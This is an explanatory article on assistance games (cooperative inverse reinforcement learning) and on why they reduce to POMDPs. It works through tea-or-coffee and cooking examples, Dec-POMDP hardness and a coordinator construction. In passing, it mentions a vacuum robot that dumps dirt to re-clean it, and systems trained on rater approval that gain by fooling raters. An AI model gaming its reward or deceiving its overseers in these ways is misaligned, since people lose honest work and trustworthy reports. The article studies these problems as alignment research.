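# Why a partially observable Markov decision process models a human-robot game in which the robot does not know the reward

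## What is the game, and what does the robot not know?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that work toward the same goal when only the person knows what the goal is. The two players, called "the human" and "the robot", act in a shared environment and collect the same reward, which the robot has to infer from the human's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form, and researchers still often call it CIRL. The paper also proves that finding the best way for the two to play can be reduced to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a standard model of a single agent that cannot see everything relevant to its decisions. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell said that the players share a goal and differ mainly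 in what information they have.

People are bad at writing down what they want, and the model is designed to address this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely. In an assistance game, nobody writes the reward down for the robot. The robot has a set of candidate reward functions, and its objective is to do well under the true one. It has no interests of its own, so the only obstacle is missing information. In economists' models of employers and employees, by contrast, the employee has separate desires that the employer must offset with incentives.

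### Decisions with and without a full view

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model in artificial intelligence of one agent making a series of decisions. At each step the environment is in some state s, a description of everything that bears on what happens next and on how good things are. The agent picks an action a. A transition distribution T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking that action in that state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The last ingredient is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts for 0.81. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest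 expected value of the discounted sum

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) divides these ingredients into an environment (states, actions, transitions) and a goal (reward and discount). With enough data, an agent can learn the environment's transition probabilities. But no amount of data is enough to identify the goal without an assumption about how goals affect behaviour, and every version of the assistance game has to make such an assumption.

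In an MDP the agent sees the state, but in a POMDP it receives only an observation o, drawn from a distribution P(o | s) that depends on the state s. Suppose a kitchen robot cannot see into the coffee machine's water tank and has to rely on a warning light. The water level is a hidden part of the state, and the light is the observation. The observation probabilities are such that the light comes on with probability 0.9 when the tank is empty and 0.1 when it is full. Because the light can be wrong, several glances give the robot more information than one, so a good policy uses the whole history of observations and actions. It can also use a summary of that history called the belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible current states.

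A POMDP, like an MDP, has a known reward function. The robot may be unsure whether the tank is empty, but it knows how bad an empty tank is. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) distinguishes a POMDP, where the robot is uncertain about the world but the reward is fixed and known, from a CIRL game, where only the human's preference is uncertain.

### The assistance game

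Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by the following ingredients:

- S, a set of world states, which both players see
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions
- Θ, a set of possible reward parameters, of which one, θ, is the true one and stays fixed for the whole game
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, a single number that counts for both players
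- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and the reward parameter
- γ, the discount factor

This game is an MDP with two players and one addition, the reward parameter θ. Both players know the formula R, and θ determines which reward function it gives. In one example from the 2016 paper, the human and the robot make paperclips and staples. θ is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how much the human prefers paperclips to staples, and making p paperclips and q staples earns θp + (1 − θ)q. The robot knows that expression but not the value of θ. A reward parameter can also contain far more than one number. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) suggest that for a coding assistant it could be a set of test cases that the finished program should pass. In their own experiments, in a version of the building game Minecraft, it is the complete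 plan of a house.

Both players know P₀, the joint prior over the starting state s₀ and θ, so the starting state can be a clue to θ. For example, a robot that starts in a kitchen with three coffee grinders has some reason to favour values of θ under which coffee matters. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) therefore defines the robot's initial belief as the distribution over θ given s₀. It also points out that the shared prior lets the human compute the robot's belief, for any given human policy, as well as the robot can. This assumption is demanding because real users seldom know what prior an engineer gave the robot.

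### One round of play

Before the first round, s₀ and θ are drawn at random from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not. In each round, both players see the current state sₜ and choose their actions. Each then sees what the other did, the reward R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) goes to both, and the next state is drawn from the transition distribution. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a turn-taking version, in which the robot sees the human's action before it chooses its own. The robot can then respond to a hint about θ in the same round instead of waiting for the next one.

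The robot's policy is a function from the history of states, human actions and robot actions to the robot's next action. The human's policy takes the same history plus θ. Neither takes past rewards as an input. This makes no difference to the human, who knows θ and can calculate every reward, but it matters for the robot, which cannot observe the rewards. The 2016 definition is easy to misread on this point, because in it both players "receive" the reward. The robot receives it only in the sense that it counts toward the total the robot is supposed to maximise.

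Suppose the robot could observe the reward. In the office-supplies example, it can make 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If it made 90 paperclips and observed a reward of 27, it could divide by 90 and learn that θ = 0.3 after one action, without the human doing anything. If it made 50 of each instead, the reward would be 50 whatever the value of θ, and it would learn nothing. In general, a robot that knows the formula R and can observe the reward can rule out every θ for which the formula would have given a different number. The human's behaviour would then be much less important as evidence, and the problem would move closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and repeats those that bring high rewards.

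It may seem odd to ask a robot to maximise something it never observes. The thing to maximise, however, is an expectation,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ],

which averages over the possible starting states and reward parameters in proportion to their prior probability, as well as over the random transitions and any randomness in the two policies. Calculating it does not require knowing which θ is true. The pair of policies that makes this number as large as possible is the optimal policy pair. Laidlaw and colleagues train an assistant by simulation on the same principle. Their program draws a goal, lets the assistant play alongside a simulated human who can see the goal, scores the result, and adjusts the assistant so as to raise the score. The scores shape the policy during training, but the policy itself takes only states and actions as input.

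The rule also allows the human to show approval. In the model, a nod, a thumbs-up or a "no, the other one" is a human action, and the robot has to interpret it like any other. What a nod indicates about θ depends on how likely people with different values of θ are to nod, and the robot's assumption about that is called the human model. Laidlaw and colleagues count treating approval as evidence as an advantage over reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, in which the training target is the approval of human raters. Raters make mistakes, so a system can gain by fooling them. In the assistance game, the robot gains nothing by fooling the human, because the score depends on the true reward. This is true of the game as defined, but it carries over to a real robot only as far as the robot's human model is right.

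*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant in which the assistant does see its reward. The game has many short rounds, and the human's preference may change from one round to the next. After each round the assistant learns what the chosen pair of actions earned, but not what other actions would have earned (bandit feedback). This information comes too late to help in that round, and the next round may bring a different preference. Over many rounds, the assistant can learn a good response to each human action, which is more like learning a code than learning a person's taste. In the 2016 game θ never changes, so if the robot could see its reward in the first round, that information would be relevant in every later round.

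### Inverse reinforcement learning and the coffee problem

The name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" refers to an older method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe IRL as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A program watches an expert, assumes that the expert's behaviour is optimal, and searches for reward functions that would make it so. Usually many reward functions fit. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every behaviour optimal. The method therefore needs a further rule, or a prior, to choose among the candidates.

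In IRL, the robot watches the human, infers her reward function and then maximises it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first objection is that the robot should not adopt her reward function as its own. A robot could use IRL to learn from people's morning behaviour that they often want coffee, but nobody wants a robot that then seeks coffee for itself. In the game, the robot's objective is always to maximise reward for the human, and learning about her reward function only makes it better at that. The shared reward R builds this objective into the game. If θ specifies that the human values having a cup of coffee in front of her, both players receive reward when she has one, and neither receives reward for a cup in front of the robot.

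Their other objection, which they consider harder to fix, concerns teaching. IRL assumes that the demonstrator does the task efficiently, but watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way for a robot to learn. An efficient person does not open the cupboard where the spare coffee is unless she has run out. She does not leave the pot on the heating plate too long, so the robot never sees what to do when somebody has. If she wanted the robot to learn, she would explain the steps and show it the cupboard. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a pot under her guidance, even if its first attempts were bad. Standard IRL excludes all of this because the demonstrator acts as though she were alone and the robot does not act at all. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac observe that once the robot's actions affect how things turn out for the human, she has a reason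 to choose some of her own actions for their influence on the robot.

The human may teach and the robot may ask, though neither is a stated goal of the game, because both players want the same reward to be high and a robot that knows more about θ can usually do more to raise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues convert this game into a POMDP in which each hidden state is a pair (s, θ). The game looks much harder to analyse than a POMDP because it has two decision-makers, one of whom knows θ and may act to reveal it, while a POMDP has a single agent who knows the reward function exactly. The reason the conversion works is easiest to see when the human has fixed habits and acts the same way whatever the robot has learned about her.

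## Why can an unknown reward be treated as a hidden part of the state?

A human with fixed habits follows one rule throughout the game. When the world is in state s and her reward parameter is θ, she takes action aᴴ with probability π(aᴴ | s, θ). These probabilities do not depend on what the robot has learned about her. She can still act differently in different states, and she can answer the robot's questions, because a question can be part of s. Her rule need not be sensible. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) study an assistant that helps a person with a hidden goal, without assuming anything about how well the person pursues it.

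Once the human's rule for choosing actions is fixed, only the robot still has choices to make. It can treat her as part of its environment, which makes its problem a POMDP because her behaviour depends on a reward the robot cannot see.

### Building the POMDP

Each state of the POMDP is a pair (s, θ), where s is the world state and θ is the reward parameter. A kitchen with 20 world states and 3 possible values of θ gives 60 such pairs. The robot sees s but not θ, so at any moment it is uncertain only about which of 3 pairs is the true one.

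Because θ stays the same for the whole game, the probability of moving from (s, θ) to a pair with a different θ is zero. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in the 2006 version of *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, interpret this as the assumption that the assistant cannot change the person's goal. A robot in this model therefore gains nothing by trying to persuade the human to want something easier to provide. The assumption also rules out a human who changes her mind, though real people do. Fern and colleagues saw users switch goals midway in informal studies, so they assigned the goals in their main experiment.

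The POMDP's actions are the robot's actions Aᴿ. The human's actions become observations. After each round the robot observes what she did and what the next world state is, and the joint probability of the two is

P(s′, aᴴ | s, θ, aᴿ) = π(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ).

The factor π is the human model. Like the 0.9 and 0.1 for the coffee machine's warning light, it links something the robot can see to something it cannot see. The factor T is the game's ordinary transition distribution, which does not depend on θ.

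Suppose a person who wants coffee reaches for the cupboard with the grinder with probability 0.8, and a person who wants tea does so with probability 0.1. The cupboard door sticks and opens only half the time. The probability that she reaches for the door and it opens is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if she wants coffee and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 if she wants tea. The ratio is 8 to 1, and it would be the same if the door had stayed shut. Once the robot has seen her reach, whether the door opens is no further evidence about what she wants. The robot learns about θ during play only through π. If it could see only the door, it would have to sum the joint probabilities over every action she might have taken, and Fern and colleagues give a formula for that case too.

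In the usual definition, which *How to be Helpful?* (Mangin, Roncone and Scassellati, 2017) also uses, an observation depends on the state the system has just entered. Here the robot observes the human's action, which depends on the state she was in when she chose it. Fern and colleagues deal with this small mismatch by including a record of the last action in the world state, so that the robot can observe it directly as part of the new state.

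The reward also needs a slight change, because the robot in this version chooses its action before it sees what the human does in the same round. Its reward for an action is therefore an average over her possible actions:

R̃(s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ π(aᴴ | s, θ) · R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), summed over aᴴ.

The POMDP takes its last two parts, the prior P₀(s₀, θ) and the discount factor γ, unchanged from the game. Researchers studying shared autonomy, in which a user and a program control a machine together, arrived at nearly the same construction. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a goal g in place of θ. The state combines the world state with g, which stays constant, and the user's policy determines the observation probabilities.

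### A known function with a hidden argument

An unknown reward can be treated as a hidden part of the state because the robot knows the reward function except for the value of one parameter, θ. The robot knows R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which covers every candidate reward function, but it does not know which θ applies in this particular game. The other three arguments are not hidden. When θ is included in the state, R is a known function of the state and actions, as a POMDP requires. The robot's uncertainty about the reward then becomes uncertainty about the state, which POMDPs are designed to handle.

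A robot can know how much a tea drinker values a cup of tea without knowing whether the person in front of it is a tea drinker. Once θ is in the state, the same mathematics applies to uncertainty about preferences and uncertainty about the world, though the distinction is still useful for deciding what the robot should ask about. A robot can have both kinds of uncertainty at once. Mangin and colleagues built a system in which a robot helps a person assemble furniture, for example by holding a table leg while the person drives in the screws. The robot cannot directly observe how far the work has got or what the person prefers, and a single POMDP models both.

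Any unknown reward function can take this form as long as there is a set of candidates, because one can label each candidate and let θ be the label of the true one. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) lets θ be a complete reward function, a list with one real number for each world state, so that R_θ(s) is the entry for s. This makes no assumption about what kinds of things people value. The robot still needs a prior over the set of candidates, Θ, and the true reward has to be in that set. If the human's real preference is missing from Θ, none of the POMDP's states describes the robot's actual situation.

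### The tea-or-coffee problem

A guest has sat down and wants a drink. She wants either tea or coffee, and the robot considers the two equally likely. Serving the right drink earns 10, serving the wrong one costs 10, and either ends the game. The robot can also ask her what she would like, which costs 2, and her answer is right with probability 0.9. Or it can wait, which costs 1 and tells it nothing. The elements of the POMDP are:

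- World states: "not served" and "served". The robot can see which of them holds.
- Reward parameter: θ is tea or coffee, and only the guest knows which.
- POMDP states: the four pairs of a world state and a value of θ. In the two "served" pairs nothing further happens and no more reward arrives.
- Actions: serve tea, serve coffee, ask, wait.
- Transitions: serving a drink moves the world from "not served" to "served". Asking and waiting leave it at "not served". θ never changes.
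- Observations: the guest answers "tea", answers "coffee", or stays silent, and the robot sees the world state as well.
- Human model: if the robot asks, she names the drink she wants with probability 0.9 and the other one with probability 0.1. Otherwise she is silent, whatever θ is.
- Prior: the game starts at "not served", with probability 0.5 for each value of θ.
- Discount factor: γ = 1, so later rewards count in full. The costs of asking and waiting already give the robot a reason not to dawdle.

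The rewards and the probabilities of her answers, at "not served", are as follows.

| Robot's action | Reward if she wants tea | Reward if she wants coffee | Chance she says "tea" if she wants tea | Chance she says "tea" if she wants coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve tea | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve coffee | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | −2 | −2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wait | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Later calculations depend on two details of the set-up. The robot moves first in each round and the guest replies within the same round, so the robot has her answer before its next choice. Her rule also has no memory, so if the robot asks twice, the second answer is right with probability 0.9 whether or not the first one was. This assumption is more realistic when errors come from a noisy room than when the guest has misunderstood the question, since she would then probably give the same wrong answer again.

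### Why a simpler model does not do the same job

Picking the most likely θ and acting as though it were true would be less work, but it can lead the robot to a worse choice. In the office-supplies example, the robot can make 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human cares either only about staples (θ = 0) or only about paperclips (θ = 1), with equal probability. If the robot guesses θ = 1, it makes 90 paperclips and earns either 90 or nothing, which averages 45. Making 50 of each earns 50 for certain, but a robot that commits to either value of θ will never do this, because making 90 of the item it assumes the human wants appears better.

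Averaging the candidate reward functions avoids this mistake. The average here is the reward for θ = 0.5, under which the mixed batch earns the most. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting on the mean θ is optimal in the deployment phase of their game, when the robot works alone and gets no more evidence. In their version, the human first makes two items. If she follows the rule they assume and makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3 and should then act as though θ were 1/6.

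The averaged reward turns the problem into an ordinary MDP over s, but this works only when the robot has finished learning, and in the tea-or-coffee problem it has not. There the averaged reward is 0 for serving either drink, −2 for asking and −1 for waiting, so the MDP's best policy is to serve something at once. Changing the numbers would not fix this, because an MDP policy assigns one action to each world state, and the world state is "not served" both before and after the guest replies. A robot that asks in that state will therefore keep asking, even after hearing "tea". Storing the guest's latest answer in s would let the robot ask once and then serve what she named, but it would not let the robot weigh three answers against each other. For this reason Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in the journal version of *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, let the assistant's policy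 depend on the whole history, any part of which may be evidence about the goal.

Turner and colleagues work out an instructive case in between. Their human says nothing about θ until some random moment and then reveals it completely. Until that moment the robot's uncertainty stays exactly as it was, so an MDP over s is enough, but the averaged reward is the wrong one to use in it. If the human has a fixed probability p of revealing θ at each step, the right reward for being in state s is

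(1 − p) · (average of R(s)) + p · (average of V*(s)),

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here V*(s) is the most the robot could earn from s onward if it knew the true reward, and both averages run over the candidate rewards. The second term gives credit to states from which the robot could serve many different goals well. Turner and colleagues compare this to an Uber driver without a passenger, who does well to wait somewhere within easy reach of a range of probable customers. As the expected time of the revelation moves off to infinity, the second term loses its influence and maximising the average reward becomes optimal again.

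Another shortcut keeps all the candidates but solves the problem separately for each one. If the robot knew θ, the human's rule would be one more source of randomness in the transitions, and the robot's problem would be an ordinary MDP. Fern and Tadepalli describe the hidden-goal problem as a collection of MDPs, one per goal, in which the assistant can't see which MDP it is in. A heuristic in Fern and colleagues' 2006 paper is to solve each MDP, work out how good each action is in each, and average these values, weighted by each goal's probability. They point out that this amounts to assuming the assistant will know the goal for certain after one step.

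In the tea-or-coffee problem, this assumption makes the robot wait forever. A robot that knew θ could always earn 10 by serving the right drink, so waiting appears to be worth −1 + 10 = 9, asking −2 + 10 = 8, and serving either drink right away 0. While the robot waits, the guest stays silent and the robot's probabilities remain 0.5 each, so it chooses to wait again. The shortcut does much better when evidence arrives whatever the robot does. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) defends using it on the ground that a person steering a robot supplies input all the time. The full POMDP does not need evidence to arrive regardless of the robot's actions, because it accounts for which actions bring evidence.

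### Comparison with unknown dynamics

Unknown transition probabilities can be treated in the same way as an unknown reward. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the agent knows the reward but has only a prior over the transition probabilities. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how adding the unknown parameters of the transition distribution to the state turns this problem into a POMDP. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) illustrates the problem with a chain of five positions. One action moves the agent along the chain with probability 0.8 and sends it back to the start with probability 0.2, and the other action has these probabilities reversed. An agent that does not know these numbers has to learn which action is which while trying to collect reward.

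The important difference is where the evidence comes from. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), the agent updates its belief from the states and actions it has been through. In the chain, an agent can try an action a hundred times, count how often it moves forward, and learn the probability without a model of anyone else. The tea-serving robot would learn nothing about θ by waiting a hundred times. It learns only from what the guest says, and only because it has a human model that connects her words to θ.

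The rewards also differ. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the enlarged problem for unknown transitions keeps the original reward function, so an agent that is unsure about the dynamics still knows the reward for each step. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ. With a fixed human, the dynamics also depend on θ in a sense, since θ affects her behaviour and her behaviour changes the world. The robot's problem can then be read as a Bayes-adaptive one in which a single unknown parameter controls both the reward and the part of the dynamics that comes from the human's actions.

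### From hidden goals to assistance games

Treating a person's goal as a hidden part of the state is older than the assistance game. The assistant POMDP, a 2006 model by Fern and colleagues, already has nearly all the parts of that game. The assistant can take several actions in a row and then choose to do nothing, which gives the person a turn. The POMDP then simulates her move by drawing it from her policy for her goal. The model uses costs where the assistance game uses rewards, and the assistant tries to keep the expected total cost of reaching the goal low. Twelve people tried such assistants in two simple computer games, one in which the assistant opened doors and one in which it helped prepare meals, and the assistants substantially reduced the effort the players needed.

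Fern and Tadepalli named the general model the hidden-goal MDP in 2010 and found that, in the worst case, it is as hard to solve as a general POMDP. The 2014 journal article added a test in which the assistant predicts which folder a user is looking for and offers shortcuts to it. In practice, the assistant usually does not have the POMDP to begin with, because it does not know the person's policy or how common each goal is. Fern and colleagues estimate both from observation, initially assuming that people are close to rational.

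Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of their assistance game in which θ stands for a goal state. This description is slightly too narrow, since Fern and colleagues allow a goal to affect the reward in any way. The more important difference, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also stress, is that a hidden-goal MDP includes the human's policy in the problem definition, along with the transitions and rewards, while the assistance game defines her available actions but not her policy.

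To get from the game back to a POMDP, one therefore has to fill in a policy for her. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) with showing that finding the robot's best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP. The reason is visible in the construction. Write ρ for the robot's policy and hₜ for the history it has seen by time t. In the game, the probability of a particular θ together with a particular course of events is

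P₀(s₀, θ) · Πₜ ρ(aᴿₜ | hₜ) · π(aᴴₜ | sₜ, θ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ),

where Πₜ means that the terms for all the time steps are multiplied together. The POMDP assigns it exactly the same probability, because its transitions and observations consist of the same factors. The expected rewards agree too, so every robot policy earns the same expected total in both problems, and a policy that is best in one is best in the other.

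Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms amount to estimating the hidden part of the state under a particular human policy π. Assuming an expert who always acts optimally gives the classic method, while assuming a noisy expert, who usually picks good actions and occasionally poor ones, gives one of the later probabilistic versions. Each choice of π gives a different POMDP, and the equivalence guarantees a best response only to the π used to define that POMDP.

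A rule of the form π(aᴴ | s, θ) is also a simplification because it has no memory. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in Minecraft and found that a model with access to the history predicted their actions better than a memoryless one. The construction can still model a human who reacts to the history if s includes the parts she reacts to, but this makes the state space larger.

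A human who chooses her policy with the robot's learning in mind is harder to accommodate. How strongly an action favours one θ over another depends on how likely she would be to take it under each θ, and therefore, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac emphasise, on her entire policy and not just the action the robot saw. The POMDP built here assumes that her policy is fixed, so these probabilities are part of the problem's description. If she can choose her policy in order to teach the robot, they have to be solved for, and this POMDP does not represent her choice.

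## What changes when the human responds to the robot?

A guest who wants tea may act differently depending on how she expects the robot to react. Suppose that in the tea-or-coffee problem the robot can no longer ask questions and the guest cannot speak. Whenever the robot waits, which still lowers the reward by 1, she raises either her left hand or her right hand. Neither hand is naturally connected with tea. If she knows the robot plans to serve tea when she raises her left hand and coffee when she raises her right, she will raise her left hand when she wants tea, and she will raise her right if she knows the robot has the opposite plan.

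The POMDP for a human with fixed habits needs a single probability that a tea drinker raises her left hand. Here that probability is 1 under one robot plan and 0 under the other. The robot has to know this probability to work out its best plan, but this probability depends on which plan the robot picks.

### Why she no longer fits into the environment

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a cooking game to explain the difficulty. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. In each round, she and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. If her choice depends only on her recipe and what is already prepared, the robot faces an ordinary POMDP. But a human who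 wants soup can start with any of the three ingredients, and only tomatoes would show the robot that she doesn't want a sandwich. Whether she should start with tomatoes for that reason depends on how the robot will respond to seeing them.

Write σ for the robot's plan, which consists of its action now, aᴿ, and its response to each thing she might do. The probability of what the robot sees next is then

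P(s′, aᴴ | s, θ, σ) = π(aᴴ | s, θ, σ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ).

For a perfectly rational human, π is 1 for the action that is best given σ and 0 for the others, if there are no ties. The formula differs from the one for a fixed human only in that σ replaces aᴿ on the left and appears in π. This change breaks the construction, because the probability of an observation in a POMDP may depend on the robot's current action but not on what the robot intends to do two rounds later.

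A human who only reacts to what the robot has already done causes no such trouble, because the state can include whatever she reacts to. Garrido-Merchán (2026) proves in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this works even if the robot cannot see her memory, as long as her rule for responding is fixed. For example, a guest's irritation after the third question becomes one more hidden variable. The result fails if her rule changes while the robot is looking for its own best policy. Garrido-Merchán notes that this happens whenever both players learn at the same time, so the usual convergence guarantees for single-agent learning algorithms no longer apply.

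### A problem with two decision-makers

If neither player's policy is given, one has to find both at once. The standard model for this is the decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in which several agents share one reward but each acts only on its own observations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines it by extending the POMDP so that transitions and rewards depend on the actions of all the agents, and each agent has its own set of possible observations. An agent's policy assigns an action to every possible history of its own observations. The aim is to find the combination of policies with the highest expected total reward.

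An assistance game is a two-agent Dec-POMDP in which the human observes the whole state (s, θ) and the robot observes only s.

Such problems can be hard when both sides have private information, as in a rescue problem from Garrido-Merchán. A victim is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Two rescuers each get a private signal that is right with probability 0.8, and each must enter a door without consulting the other. Together they score 10 points if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. If they lose 2 points for entering different doors, they should both follow their signals, for an average of 5.36. If they lose 20, following the signals averages −0.4, and they do better to ignore the signals and both enter a prearranged door, which averages 0. A planner who saw both signals would average 6 in either case.

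Each rescuer thus has to predict a partner who is acting on information she cannot see. Over several rounds, she needs both a probability distribution over the doors and beliefs about what her partner has seen, what her partner thinks she has seen, and so on. A single agent can plan separately for each history it might have, because its best action after one history doesn't depend on what it would have done after a different one. In a team, an agent's best action after one history depends on what the other agent would do after each history it might have had, so the team has to choose these actions together.

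Bernstein and colleagues measure how hard this is by asking whether any combination of policies earns at least a given amount within a given number of rounds. They prove that for two or more agents, this yes-or-no question is NEXP-complete. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) contains the problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, although finding the solution may take much longer. A "complete" problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class.

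Two things follow from the proof. No algorithm can solve all Dec-POMDPs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This is certain, and doesn't rest on an unproven conjecture as many statements about hardness do. The other consequence is only very likely: in the worst case, an exact algorithm will need doubly exponential time. For a problem of size 6, 2⁶ is 64, while 2 to the power 2⁶ is about 18 billion billion. Exact algorithms for POMDPs with a fixed number of rounds need "only" exponential time. (Both results assume fewer rounds than states.)

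The proof uses a puzzle about covering a huge square grid with tiles, where only certain tiles may be neighbours. Bernstein and colleagues turn it into a game for two agents. Each agent is told one position on the grid, without seeing the other's, and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if their two answers could not belong to the same correct tiling. They can be sure of never losing a point only if a correct tiling of the whole grid exists, so anyone who could solve the game could solve the puzzle.

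This result applies to Dec-POMDPs in general and does not establish how hard assistance games are. In the tiling game, each agent knows a position that the other does not, but in an assistance game the human sees everything the robot sees, so the robot has no private information. Special structure of this kind can greatly affect how hard a problem is. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify classes of team problems that range in difficulty from NEXP to polynomial time.

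### An imaginary coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, turn team problems into single-agent problems by imagining a coordinator who sees only the information that all the players have. Because the right action for a player may depend on something only that player knows, the coordinator gives each player a rule that assigns an action to each thing the player might privately know. The player then uses the rule to look up its action.

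They illustrate the method with two controllers who each see one shared bit and one private bit, then choose between two actions. A strategy specifies an action for each of the four combinations of bits, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and there are 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator sees the shared bit and, for each of its two values, chooses one of four rules for each controller, which makes 16 pairs of rules per value. The choice for one value does not affect the cost under the other, so the coordinator can handle the two cases separately and compare only 32 pairs in total.

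The coordinator does not have to exist. Its instructions depend only on what all the players know, so each player can calculate them alone if they all know the coordinator's strategy.

In an assistance game, both players see every world state and every action. The robot has no private information, so the coordinator can give it an action. The human's only private information is θ, so the coordinator gives her a decision rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. In the cooking game, one possible instruction is "the robot prepares bread; the human prepares bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup".

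The coordinator does not know θ either. It learns about θ by watching how the human acts under the rule it gave her. With two hands and two drinks, the guest has four possible decision rules: always left, always right, left for tea and right for coffee, or the reverse. Suppose the coordinator tells the robot to wait and gives the guest the rule "left for tea, right for coffee". If she raises her left hand, the coordinator knows that she wants tea, and in the next round it tells the robot to serve tea. The total reward is −1 + 10 = 9. Under either "always" rule, the coordinator would learn nothing from her hand, and its best option would be to have the robot serve a drink at once, for an average reward of 0. A planner who knew θ from the start would get 10, so even when the pair cooperate perfectly, they get 1 less because the robot does not know θ.

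The coordinator removes the circularity by choosing the robot's action and the human's decision rule together. The decision rule is then part of the coordinator's action, and it determines the probability that a tea drinker raises her left hand. This fits a POMDP, which allows the probability of an observation to depend on the current action.

### The reduction to a POMDP

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this method in Theorem 1 of their 2016 paper. For any assistance game with world states S and reward parameters Θ, there is a POMDP with a single actor and |S| · |Θ| hidden states, such that every pair of policies in the game has a counterpart in the POMDP that earns the same discounted reward. (The bars stand for the number of elements in a set.) The single actor is the coordinator, and the POMDP has the following parts:

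- States: the pairs (s, θ), with the game's own prior P₀ over the starting pair.
- Actions: pairs (δ, aᴿ), where δ is a decision rule from Θ to Aᴴ and aᴿ is an action for the robot.
- Observations: the human's action and the world state.
- Transitions and rewards: those of the game, with the human taking the action δ(θ).

To prove the theorem, we show that the coordinator can imitate any pair of human and robot policies. After any history h of states and actions, the robot's policy depends only on h, which the coordinator has also seen, so the coordinator can choose the same action. The human's policy also depends on θ, which the coordinator doesn't know. But the coordinator can list the action her policy prescribes at h for each value of θ, and this list is a decision rule. When she applies it to the true θ, she takes the same action as under her original policy. Every course of events therefore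 has the same probability as before and earns the same reward.

The two players can also imitate any coordinator strategy, because both can compute its instructions from the history they share. The robot carries out the action it is assigned, and the human looks up the action for her θ in the decision rule. The best coordinator strategy therefore does exactly as well as the optimal policy pair. It also follows that, in some optimal pair, the robot needs only the current world state and its belief about θ to choose its action.

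The argument loses nothing because θ is the only thing the human knows that the coordinator does not, and a decision rule assigns an action to every possible θ. If she also received private observations during the game, such as sounds the robot could not hear, the rule would have to assign an action to every combination of θ and possible observations. For the same reason, a robot with a private sensor would need its own decision rule.

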